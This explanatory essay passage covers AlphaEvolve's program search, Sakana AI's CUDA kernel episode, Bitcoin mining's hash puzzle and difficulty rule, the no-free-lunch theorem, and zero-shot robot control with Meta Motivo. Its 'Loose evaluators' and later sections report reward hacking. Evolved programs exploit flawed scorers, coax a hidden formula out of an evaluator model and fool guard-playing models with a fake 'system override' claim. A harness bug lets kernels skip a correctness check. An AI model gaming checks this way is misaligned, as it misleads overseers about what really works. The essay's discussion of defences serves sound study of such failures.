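AlphaEvolve searches among programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain it with a problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. The task is to draw as many edges as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four edges. An ordinary local search starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score goes up. The score is the number of edges, less a penalty for any forbidden shapes. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs instead, and repeats four steps:

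1. It picks some of the better-scoring programs and passes them to a language model, along with the user's advice.
2. The language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The user's evaluator, normally a deterministic program, runs each version and gives it a score.
4. The versions with the highest scores become the basis for later rounds.

An evolved program can output a graph directly, but the mathematicians more often used what they call search mode, in which each evolved program searches for graphs. The evaluator gives the program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best graph so far, and scores it by the best graph it finds. Calls to a language model are slow and expensive, but in this mode a single call can start a search through millions of graphs. Programs that explore widely may do best at the beginning, and those that make fine adjustments may do best near the end.

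AlphaEvolve's outer loop has a slot for the goal, like the ideal optimiser Arbital describes, but the programs it evolves do not, because the loop selects each one for its results on a particular objective. Garfinkel's claim that goals and skills form together therefore describes these programs better than it describes AlphaEvolve itself. Still, the programs are not completely tied to one task. In geometry, Georgiev and his co-authors found that a procedure that worked for one number of points was often a good start for another.

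An AlphaEvolve user has to supply a description of the task in words, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes doing this for encryption software, and other users have given AlphaEvolve objectives in data-centre scheduling and circuit design. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but getting the goal right can take far longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

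An evaluator has to run thousands of times without a person's help. That rules out goals that only a person can judge, such as the elegance of a proof, and goals whose results take months to appear. It also rules out most questions about what is impossible. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Mathematicians have proved that the number can't exceed 868, and the team had no good way to use AlphaEvolve to lower that limit.

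The score also has to reward partial progress. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius, each touching all the others. The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, but it gives a near miss no more credit than a wide one. Georgiev and colleagues instead took the distance between the central axes of each pair, which is 2 when cylinders of radius 1 touch, and minimised

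Σ (2 − distance)², summed over all pairs.

A perfect arrangement is the best possible answer under either score, but only the formula gives better scores to arrangements that are closer to perfect. Within two hours AlphaEvolve had reduced the sum to around 10⁻²³, close enough for mathematicians to try to turn the result into a rigorous proof. With eight cylinders it could not get below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the limit. How well a search does therefore depends on how its user writes the goal. For some goals, such as finding an input that produces a particular hash, no known search does better than random guessing.

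### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several, though they give no exact count. For example, it packed 11 unit cubes into a box with sides of about 2.895, where the previous best was 2.912. It also failed on some problems. When asked for a long sequence of plus and minus ones that stays balanced in a particular sense, it reached 200 terms alone and 380 with a hint, but the longest possible sequence has 1,160.

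AlphaEvolve and integer programming have both been applied to the problem of writing N! (1 × 2 × … × N) as a product of N factors and making the smallest factor as large as possible. For N = 4 the answer is 2, because 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. AlphaEvolve improved on an earlier program's results for 20 values of N. Other mathematicians later used integer programming to calculate the exact answers, which showed that AlphaEvolve had found the best possible answer in ten of the 20 cases. For N = 460 it had reached 138, but the best possible answer was 141. An integer programming solver also proves that no better answer exists, which AlphaEvolve could not have done.

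The loop is the same for every problem, but the language model's training covers some problems much better than others. For several classic inequalities, the model proposed the known answer almost immediately. User advice also made a large difference. Researchers had spent months trying to place 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three formed an isosceles triangle, and had managed 110. The team advised AlphaEvolve to look for nearly symmetrical arrangements with most points near the edge, and after a few days it found one with 112. The advice didn't change the scoring function, but it did supply some of the skill needed to find the arrangement. So a user can give the program a new goal without changing the rest of it, but can't expect it to do equally well on every goal.

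Sometimes a user only needs to reverse part of an existing goal. Urbina and colleagues did this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), using a program that generates candidate medicines. The program normally lowers a molecule's score for predicted toxicity. As an exercise for a conference on the misuse of science, they made it raise the score instead, and it proposed molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. They made none of the molecules, and published the result as a warning. Reversing the sign seems to work better here than in chess, because a toxicity prediction is about the molecule and its accuracy doesn't depend on the user's aim, whereas a chess evaluation assumes that both players are trying to win and so misleads a player who is trying to lose.

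### Loose evaluators

Several times AlphaEvolve found a flaw in the evaluator instead of a solution to the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". It happened on the first problem they tried, which concerned the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself. The evaluator estimated areas under curves by checking each curve at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a wildly irregular one that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. The team say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size. They did this on related problems and improved on every previous record.

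Another flaw appeared in a problem about how few triangles a graph can have for a given share of all possible edges. A very large graph can have half of all possible edges and no triangles, but one with two-thirds of them must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Mathematicians already knew the exact minimum for every share of edges, so the problem tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted each one's share of triangles against its share of edges. The evaluator then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving smaller areas better scores.

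The true curve bulges upwards between one-half and two-thirds. Halfway between them, a straight line gives a minimum of 11.1%, but the real minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the straight lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its total area was smaller than the true area. The team knew the true area, so it quickly saw the mistake.

The team fixed the evaluator using two facts. Removing edges never adds triangles, so each graph sets an upper limit on the minimum for every smaller share of edges. Adding edges raises the minimum share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of edges. The evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all the lines. In the example, the value halfway between the two graphs becomes 22.2%, the lower of 22.2% from one graph and 25%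 from the other. This is higher than the true minimum, but the method never gives a value below it, so AlphaEvolve could reduce the area only by proposing better graphs. With this evaluator, it converged on the correct curve.

The team also tried evaluators that were partly language models. In a guessing game, an evolved program earned 1,000 units of play money for identifying a hidden mathematical function, and could pay 10 units to put a simple question to a language model that had been given the answer. The team had to use a cheap model because scoring one program took hundreds of calls. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but certain phrasings sometimes got it to include the formula in its reply, and the highest-scoring programs came to be those that extracted the formula fastest. The team then accepted only "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped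 the leak, but the model still got many answers wrong. The resulting programs beat those that could not ask questions, but were less reliable than the team had hoped.

In a logic puzzle, cheap language models played three guards, some of whom lie. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy worth $110 a game, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the models could not follow its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later versions tried to trick the models into abandoning their roles and telling the truth. The first few earned between $96 and $103, and the last, which told the guards that a system override was in effect, earned the full $110. The team reports no fix for this loophole.

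In other problems, the mathematicians blocked loopholes in advance. Rounding errors can make two almost parallel cylinders appear to touch, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a cube of side 100. For a problem about polygons, they adjusted the score so that AlphaEvolve could not gain by moving corners very close together or very far apart. A stricter evaluator is often slower, which matters when it has to check many programs. In one problem, they weighed a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals against a slow one that used exact fractions.

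### Guarding the score

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that subtracting a penalty for breaking a rule may not stop AlphaEvolve from breaking it, because a solution that breaks the rule can still score higher after the penalty. The guide recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, telling the language model that such solutions are invalid whatever they score. It also warns that when a score combines several measures, AlphaEvolve may raise one and ignore the rest.

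In the guide, Google Cloud also advises users to hide the scoring code from the language model, check that nothing outside the permitted section has changed, and run each program twice to see whether the answers agree. A program that finishes within microseconds probably has the answer written into it. Google Cloud suggests testing the highest-scoring programs on data that was not used in the search.

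*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if a program in an evolving population gets an inflated score by exploiting the evaluator, the system keeps choosing it as a parent, and the trick spreads until further search is pointless. The paper introduces Vesper, a system in which a separate language-model agent reads the code of each program that passes the evaluator and decides whether it really solves the problem. Programs that fail this check can't become parents. The check may catch tricks that a numerical score misses, but evolved programs might exploit it too, as they exploited a language model in the guessing game.

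Anyone can now run a search of this kind. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve under different conditions, so the comparison is rough.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. Kernels are small programs that run on a graphics chip, and CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing them. The AI CUDA Engineer translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into kernels and then evolved them for speed. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's own.

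The goal was a kernel that gave the right output and ran quickly. The company's test harness, which ran and timed the kernels, was supposed to check both. But users on X could not reproduce the gains, and one measured a slowdown to a third of the normal speed. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in the company's code.

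Sakana AI soon published a correction, which is quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster. The company said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had strengthened the harness and closed many of these loopholes. The copy of the statement on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* ends with an apology and a promise to revise the paper and its results.

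Accounts differ on how much of the achievement was real. The press report that Kowatek reposted says the system didn't work, while Import AI found some of the results impressive and only some of the kernels bogus. The problem with the evolved triangle graphs was apparent because they scored better than a known optimum. Sakana AI had no known optimum for comparison, so a bogus kernel with an exceptional score could be mistaken for a good one until someone else ran it.

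### Two descriptions of a loophole

In these episodes, the program can be described as pursuing its goal exactly as written, where the goal was whatever number the evaluator returned. A designer can use this description to predict what a search will do and to see what needs repair. In the triangle problem, the team changed only the evaluator and the same search then found the right curve, which would not have happened if the search had been at fault.

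An AlphaEvolve user writes the goal twice, in words for the language model and in code for the evaluator, but only the code determines which programs the search keeps. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a way to tile square grids of every size with as few rectangles as possible, subject to some rules, but their evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found tilings that were the best possible for those sizes but unreliable for others. Sakana AI likewise wanted kernels that were both correct and fast, but its search also rewarded kernels that exploited the bug in its harness.

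The other description is that the evaluator never contained the designer's goal. The kitchen manager wanted hot lunches, but the solver received a formula about vans and minutes. On this view, a loophole reveals a gap that was there from the start, and closing one gap leaves others open. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which studies coding agents, takes this position and calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in language-model agents, cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy is hackable, meaning that a higher score can go with a worse result. A particular search may never reach a situation where this happens.

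The gap is more serious in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, a designer can sometimes write down the goal itself. A program can check every set of three among 112 grid points using whole-number arithmetic, and if no three form an isosceles triangle, the problem is solved, no matter how the points were found. For a kernel, "the same output as the original on every input" is just as precise, but nobody can test every input. The manager's wishes are harder still to write down, because the manager won't think of many of them until a plan violates them. Both descriptions fit all three cases, but the second matters less in practice when the designer can check more of the goal exactly.

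A surprising score can also mean that the designer was wrong about the problem. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers would make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all other pairs. It failed to rule out some of them, and the researchers realised that they had overlooked a consequence of the problem's condition that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities based on the result, and another mathematician later proved both.

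## Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank, and its users share a single record of payments, the blockchain. Miners, who range from hobbyists to listed companies, compete to add the next block of payments by solving a numerical puzzle. The first to solve it receives newly created bitcoins. A near miss doesn't help a mining program choose its next guess, whereas AlphaEvolve could improve its cylinders step by step because a better arrangement got a better score. The solution to a mining puzzle has no use outside Bitcoin, so mining is probably the closest real equivalent to Bostrom's agent that counts grains of sand.

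### The hash puzzle

A miner's computer takes a summary of the new block, adds a number (the nonce) and runs the result through SHA-256, a close relative of the SHA512 function in Arbital's example. The output, called a hash, is a 256-bit number. If it is below a set target, the miner wins. Otherwise the computer changes the nonce and tries again. Other users can check a solution immediately, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains, because they don't have to repeat the search.

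In hexadecimal, which has 16 digits, the hash of "Hello, world!0" starts with 1312, but the hash of "Hello, world!1" starts with e9af. Suppose that a hash meets the target if its first digit is 0, which is true of one value in 16. The computer always needs at least one try, and 15 times out of 16 it ends up back where it started. The expected number of tries, E, is therefore

E = 1 + (15/16)E,

which gives E = 16. Sixteen tries in a row will all fail about 36% of the time, and a miner who has just had that bad luck still needs another 16 on average. This keeps the competition open to small miners. Someone with 1% of the world's mining power can expect to win 1% of the blocks. If each try built on the last, the largest miner would nearly always finish first.

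The real target is much harder to meet. The Bitcoin Wiki treats a hash as a random number between 0 and 2²⁵⁶ − 1, and gives the target as 65,535 × 2²⁰⁸ / D, where D is the current difficulty. Dividing the number of possible hashes by the target gives the expected number of tries:

D × 2⁴⁸ / 65,535, or about D × 2³².

*Bitcoin mining difficulty* (Cook, 2026) puts the combined speed of the world's miners at about 10²¹ hashes a second. At that speed, they make 6 × 10²³ tries in ten minutes, the intended time between blocks. That many tries per block corresponds to a difficulty of about 140 trillion. Each try is as likely to succeed as a fair coin is to land heads 79 times in a row.

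New miners would make blocks arrive faster if the difficulty stayed the same, so Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty to keep blocks about ten minutes apart, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, each computer that keeps a full copy of the record multiplies the difficulty by the intended time and divides it by the actual time. In an example from Learn Me a Bitcoin, blocks took nine minutes each, so the difficulty rises by a factor of 20,160 / 18,144, or 1.11. No single adjustment can exceed a factor of four in either direction, according to Mapping Bitcoin's *Difficulty adjustment*. If half the world's miners stopped on the day of an adjustment, blocks would take 20 minutes each for the next four weeks, and then the difficulty would halve.

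### Goals without a pattern

A chess engine can beat a player that moves at random because a position that is good now is usually still good a few moves later. Mining has no similar pattern for a program to use. The known shortcuts reduce the arithmetic in each try but don't make that try more likely to succeed, so even the most sophisticated search program would choose nonces no better than a loop that counts up from zero.

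David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general result about search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They assumed a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores. A search method looks at one option after another, never the same one twice, and can use the scores so far to decide where to look next. They judged a method only by the scores it finds, ignoring the time it spends deciding. Let d be the sequence of scores that a method finds in its first m looks, and let f be a function that gives each option a score. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

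Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible f.

Every method therefore does equally well on average, if all functions are equally likely.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible arrangements, and the aim is to find a 1. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right succeeds on the first look in four arrangements, on the second in two and on the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no 1. Someone who starts in the middle gets the same results. For every arrangement with a 1 in the next box, there is another that differs only in having a 0 there, so the boxes already open provide no clue. Now suppose that exactly two neighbouring boxes contain a 1. The middle box must be one of them, so starting there always succeeds on the first look, while starting on the left fails on the first look half the time.

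The theorem's result depends mainly on the assumption that all functions are equally likely. When there are many options, almost every possible function is a patternless list of scores, so problems that resemble mining dominate the average. Delivery routes and chess positions are unusual by this standard, and search methods succeed on them by exploiting their regularities. The theorem does not prove that mining is hard, because it concerns an average over all functions and SHA-256 is one particular function with a short definition. The evidence that mining is hard is that cryptographers have looked for a usable pattern in SHA-256 and nobody has published one, although no proof rules one out.

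Arbital sums up its version of the orthogonality thesis by saying that agents are "as tractable as their goals". Its imaginary agent, which wants the hash of the universe's quantum state to be zero, has an even harder goal than a Bitcoin miner. A miner's computer can calculate the hash of each candidate block, but no agent could measure the whole universe to calculate its hash. Bitcoin's rules also set a target that miners can meet by guessing. If the rules required a hash of exactly zero, all the world's miners together would need more than 10⁴⁸ years to find one at their speed of early 2026.

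The claim that an intelligent agent could have "any goal" can't mean that it could achieve any goal, or that its intelligence would help equally with all of them. Even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis doesn't include either claim. Arbital explicitly excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

A superintelligent miner would still have an advantage. It couldn't guess better, but it could design faster chips and find cheaper electricity, since chips and power grids follow patterns that an intelligent agent can learn. Human miners have competed this way since 2009.

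### Chips and electricity

Miners first used ordinary laptops, then graphics cards, then programmable chips, and from 2013 ASICs, which are chips designed for a single task. The Congressional Research Service quotes a comparison between one ASIC machine, the Antminer S9, and PlayStation 3 consoles. The S9 can make 14 trillion tries a second on 1,372 watts. Matching it would take more than half a million consoles, which would use 40 million watts. A newer Antminer uses about a fifth as much energy per try as the S9.

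The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 firms with nearly half of the world's mining power. It estimated that in June 2024 the average machine used 28.2 joules per trillion hashes, 24% less than a year earlier. At the time, miners were computing about 557 million trillion hashes a second, so they used about 15.7 gigawatts, or 138 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity. The manufacturer Bitmain had 82% of the hardware market.

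The centre's latest estimate is about 190 TWh a year as of December 2025, 38% more than 18 months earlier. Alexander Neumueller, a researcher at the centre, presented the figure at a conference, and The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* describes it as preliminary. The underlying survey covers just over half of global mining power, and willingness to take part varies by company and region.

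The difficulty rule has kept better chips from reducing mining's total electricity use. If every miner doubled their speed, the difficulty would soon double too, and they would share the same number of new bitcoins as before. A miner gains only by being more efficient than the others, and may then find it profitable to buy more machines.

The price of bitcoin has more influence on electricity use. Miners receive 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or 450 a day at one block every ten minutes. At the price on 5 March 2026, about $71,000 per bitcoin, that is worth $11.7 billion a year. The typical miner in the Cambridge survey paid $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity. At that rate, miners could buy about 260 TWh a year if they spent all their new bitcoins on electricity. This is only a rough ceiling, since miners also have other costs and collect transaction fees, but it rises and falls with the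 price. The number of new bitcoins per block also halves about every four years.

### The program, the miner and the network

The mining program tries nonces and stops when someone unplugs the machine. It does nothing to acquire electricity or chips. A person chose the machine, signed the power contract and will sell the bitcoins. The mining chip, an ASIC, has the goal of finding a hash below a target in roughly the sense that a thermostat has the goal of a warm room. The target is an input, but SHA-256 is built into the chip and no setting can change it.

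People who mine bitcoin mostly want money. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for its daily electricity index assumes that miners are rational economic agents who only use profitable hardware. Nobody can measure the machines' electricity use directly, because they are scattered around the world, so the centre uses this assumption to calculate a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. The assumption helps to predict what miners will do, so by McCarthy's test they have the goal of profit.

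The network as a whole has a different goal, which is to add a block about every ten minutes. It passes Armstrong's informal test of reaching similar outcomes from very different starting positions. When China cracked down on mining in 2021, miners there shut down or moved abroad, and the combined speed of the world's miners dropped noticeably. The difficulty fell with it, and the network went on producing blocks at about the usual rate. No miner needs to care about the ten-minute interval, because the rule for adjusting the difficulty is in the software that miners and other users run.

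### Is Bitcoin a paperclip maximiser?

According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, the paperclip maximiser thought experiment shows that an AI with apparently innocuous values could destroy people as a side effect of consuming resources they need to survive. Some people who discuss AI online see Bitcoin as a crude paperclip maximiser, because mining uses more electricity than many countries to solve a puzzle with no use outside Bitcoin.

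Defenders of the comparison accept that nothing in the Bitcoin software is intelligent, but reply that it doesn't have to be, because the system pays outsiders who are. Engineers design better chips and managers look for cheap power, all to find low hashes that none of them would otherwise want. Some defenders imagine miners buying weapons to protect the network.

The system is also hard to stop. China banned all cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, but that December it still had 21% of Bitcoin mining, behind the United States with 38%, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. Some miners had reportedly carried on illegally and others had moved abroad.

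Unlike a paperclip maximiser, Bitcoin has no component that works out which actions would lead to more hashes. The network doesn't reward a higher total number of hashes, since extra hashes only raise the difficulty. The supply of new bitcoins also follows a fixed schedule and ends at 21 million, whereas a paperclip maximiser's goal has no limit.

Miners also leave when something else pays better. According to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*, the investment firm CoinShares estimated in 2026 that AI data centres earned around $1.5 million a year in profit per megawatt, against $0.5 million for mining. One listed company, Keel, stopped mining in June. Another, Core Scientific, paid $41.9 million to cancel an order for highly efficient mining chips, which an agent that valued hashes for their own sake would not have done. Total mining power worldwide had fallen over six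 months for the first time since the Chinese ban. CoinShares compared this to earlier slumps that followed a halving of the reward, and did not think mining was dying.

The critics have the stronger case that Bitcoin is not a single agent with a drive to expand. When mining becomes unprofitable, miners switch off their machines, whereas a paperclip maximiser would look for another way to continue. But the defenders are right that a pointless goal can attract a great deal of human skill and electricity without any machine wanting to achieve it. People who live near a mine may pay more for power whether or not Bitcoin is an agent.

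### Replacing the puzzle

Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to let anyone change its goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Bitcoin's software has no such defence. A programmer can download it and swap SHA-256 for another function. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that anyone may do this, but that the new version succeeds only if users adopt it. Miners have good reason to oppose the change, because it would make their ASICs worthless.

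The puzzle helps Bitcoin's users agree on one record of payments. They accept the chain of blocks that took the most work to build, so anyone who wanted to rewrite past payments would have to redo that work faster than all the honest miners together, which would be very expensive. Any puzzle that replaced this one would have to be just as hard to solve and as easy to check, with adjustable difficulty. It would also have to depend on the contents of the block, so that an attacker couldn't prepare solutions in advance. These conditions rule out most useful work, such as designing medicines.

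Primecoin, a currency launched in 2013 by a programmer using the name Sunny King, replaces Bitcoin's hash puzzle with a search for prime numbers. Its miners look for chains of primes in which each number is, for example, twice the previous one plus 1, such as 2, 5, 11, 23 and 47. The next number would be 95, which is 5 × 19, so this chain has only five primes. Real chains use far larger numbers, and longer chains count as more difficult. Each chain must be built from a multiple of the block's hash, so miners can't reuse old chains. Unlike hashes, primes have patterns that a program can exploit. For instance, it can quickly discard most candidates by checking whether small numbers divide them. A Primecoin miner can therefore gain an advantage with better software as well as faster machines.

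Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency network, stopped using puzzles on 15 September 2022, in an event known as the Merge. It switched to proof of stake, in which participants called validators lock up some of their own currency as a deposit. The software chooses validators at random to propose blocks, favouring those with larger deposits, and validators who break the rules can lose money. An attacker would need to buy a huge amount of the currency instead of chips and electricity. Ethereum's users still wanted an agreed record of payments, so the change replaced the instrumental goal of solving puzzles but kept the final goal.

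The Merge took place without a formal vote. Several teams of developers had to write compatible software, and the people who ran Ethereum's computers had to install it. Enough owners of the currency also had to put up deposits, which they had done since December 2020 on a separate chain that ran alongside the old one. Exchanges and the issuers of the main dollar-backed tokens then had to treat the new chain as the real Ethereum. The miners, who were about to lose their income, did not have to agree, because computers with the new software would ignore their blocks. A few kept the old chain going under another name, and its currency was soon worth a tiny fraction of Ethereum's. The Congressional Research Service writes that changes to Bitcoin's rules require consensus among participants, by which it means miners. The Merge suggests that a network can change its puzzle without miners' consent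 if almost everyone else accepts the change.

Ethereum's power demand fell from 2.44 gigawatts to 235 kilowatts, according to Cambridge figures in the South China Morning Post's *Ethereum’s post-Merge energy usage shows how blockchain tech can align*. Neumueller later measured the power that typical computers drew at the socket and scaled it up to the network's roughly 8,522 machines in *Ethereum After the Merge*. His estimate was about 900 kilowatts, still more than 99.9% below the level before the change. The worldwide saving may have been smaller, because some Ethereum miners moved their machines to other currencies that still used puzzles.

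## Robot controllers that take the goal as an input

Most trained robot controllers are nearly as specialised as a Bitcoin mining chip, which can compute only one function. An engineer writes a reward function for walking, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until the robot walks. If the robot has to crouch instead, the engineer writes another reward function and trains again.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is meant to avoid the second round of training. The agent first practises in a simulated world without a task reward. A user then supplies a reward function, and the agent has to act on it straight away. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) rules out further training at this point, along with explicit planning and other heavy computation. Such a controller is a difficult case for Garfinkel's argument against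 process orthogonality, which is that goals and skills form together in training, because the user's goal arrives after training has ended.

### One table for two goals

A robot might start on B, the middle square in a row of three, A, B and C. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring square. The first step has a weight of 1, and a discount of 0.5 halves the weight at each later step. The discounted visits to a square are the total weight of the steps the robot spends there. If the robot goes left and stays there, it spends the first step on B, which gives B 1 discounted visit, and all later steps on A, which gives A ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

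Suppose that each step on A earns a reward of 2, each step on B costs 1, and each step on C earns 1. To find the value of going left, multiply the visits by the rewards and add the results:

1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = 1.

The same calculation works for the other behaviours, and for the opposite goal:

| Behaviour | Visits to A, B, C | Value with rewards 2, −1, 1 | Value with rewards −2, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
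| Go left and stay there | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on B | 0, 2, 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Go right and stay there | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Going left is best under the first set of rewards, and staying on B is best when those rewards are negated. Each route's visits are the same in both cases, so one table works for both goals. It also works for any other rewards on these squares, because every other route from B is a weighted average of the three rows and so can't beat the best of them. For example, a robot that paces between B and A makes ⅔ of a visit to A and 1⅓ visits to B, which is a weighted average of the first two rows.

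Researchers call these discounted visits the successor measure. For an agent that starts in state s and follows a policy π, Di Ventura and colleagues write the visits to state x as

M(s, x) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = x) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is the discount and sₜ is the state at step t. The term 1(sₜ = x) equals 1 when the agent is in state x and 0 when it is somewhere else. The value of the policy for a reward function r is then

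V(s) = Σ M(s, x) r(x), summed over all states x.

The usual definition of value adds up discounted rewards step by step. This formula adds up the same rewards but groups them by the state the agent is in. M depends on the policy and on how the world works, and only r depends on the goal.

### From a reward to an action

A complete table needs a row for every policy worth considering, so it is possible only for the smallest worlds. Di Ventura and colleagues use a test world with 104 squares and four actions. Choosing one action for each square gives 4¹⁰⁴ policies, or about 4 × 10⁶². A robot's joints also move continuously, so its states can't all be listed.

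The forward-backward method, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier developed into its present form in 2021, replaces the table with two neural networks. The backward network, B, turns any state x into a short list of numbers. The forward network, F, turns the current state s, a possible action a and a vector z into another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives an estimate of future visits:

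M(s, a, x) ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(x)] ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is how common state x is in the training data.

The vector z carries the goal. To calculate it, the user's computer takes a large sample of states, works out the reward r(x) for each one, multiplies it by B(x) and averages the results:

z = average of r(x) B(x).

Substituting the estimate of M into the formula for value gives Σ [F(s, a, z) · B(x)] ρ(x) r(x). F doesn't depend on x, so it comes outside the sum, and what remains inside is the average that defines z. The value of taking action a is therefore approximately

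F(s, a, z) · z,

and the policy picks the action for which this number is highest. The vector z appears twice because it does two jobs. Inside F it identifies the policy that the robot will follow after this action, and outside F it stands for the reward. A robot has too many possible actions to compare one by one, so in practice a third network learns to produce a good action directly from s and z.

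Training relies on the rule that the visits from a state must equal one visit to that state plus the discounted visits from the next. In the three-square world, a robot that stays on square A makes 2 visits to A, so going left from square B should give one visit to B plus half of 2 visits to A, which agrees with the table. The training algorithm tries many vectors z and adjusts F and B until their estimates roughly satisfy this rule. At the same time, it adjusts the policy for each z to choose actions with higher values.

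Nobody writes a task reward for this stage, but each z represents some reward, and training makes the policy for that z better at earning it. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore classify the method as "pseudo reward-free". The controller is trained on many goals before the user chooses one.

Negating the goal causes less trouble here than it did in chess, where WorstFish had no predictions suited to its new goal. Negating the reward turns z into −z. Given −z, F predicts the visits of a different policy, one trained for the opposite reward.

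### Meta Motivo

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues used this method to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). Meta Motivo is a behavioural foundation model, a controller that learns a broad range of movements and then adapts to many tasks. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists many others, but most of those designed for humanoids learn by copying a target pose or movement. Meta Motivo can copy movements and can also take a reward function as input.

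In theory, the forward-backward method finds the best policy for any reward if its vectors are long enough and its data cover every state. This is hard to achieve for a humanoid, which is unstable and has a state made up of 358 numbers. Random exploration seldom produces useful movement, and training with short vectors and incomplete data tends to yield only a few policies, none of them much good for the tasks people care about.

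Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added about 29 hours of recordings of people, in 8,902 clips from the motion-capture collection AMASS. Another network, the discriminator, learned to tell states in the recordings from states that the controller reached. The controller's training objective combined the reward that z stood for with a bonus for states that the discriminator classified as human. Both parts of the objective helped. When the team trained with the bonus alone, the controller got worse at earning rewards and copying movements.

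The team tested Meta Motivo on 45 reward functions, 50 poses and 990 recorded movements that it had not trained on. For comparison, they trained a separate agent from scratch for each task. They also built a larger version of Meta Motivo, with 288 million parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of 25 million.

| Test | Agents trained for one task | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
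|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward on 45 reward functions | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Success at reaching 50 poses | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Success at copying unfamiliar movements | 94% | 83% | 84% |

On the reward functions, the smaller model earned 61% as much reward as the specialists, and the larger one earned 72%. The comparison slightly favours the specialists, because their scores for rewards and poses come from the best of five training runs, while the smaller model's are averages over five runs. Even so, a user who can train an agent for one task will usually get a higher score that way.

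Meta Motivo is much quicker to redirect. It took about ten seconds to turn a new reward into z, and another two to run a 300-step episode. The team also tried a planner that used a perfect model of the simulated world to search for good actions as it went along, much as a chess engine does. It scored 178.5, about the same as the larger Meta Motivo, but took at least half an hour per episode.

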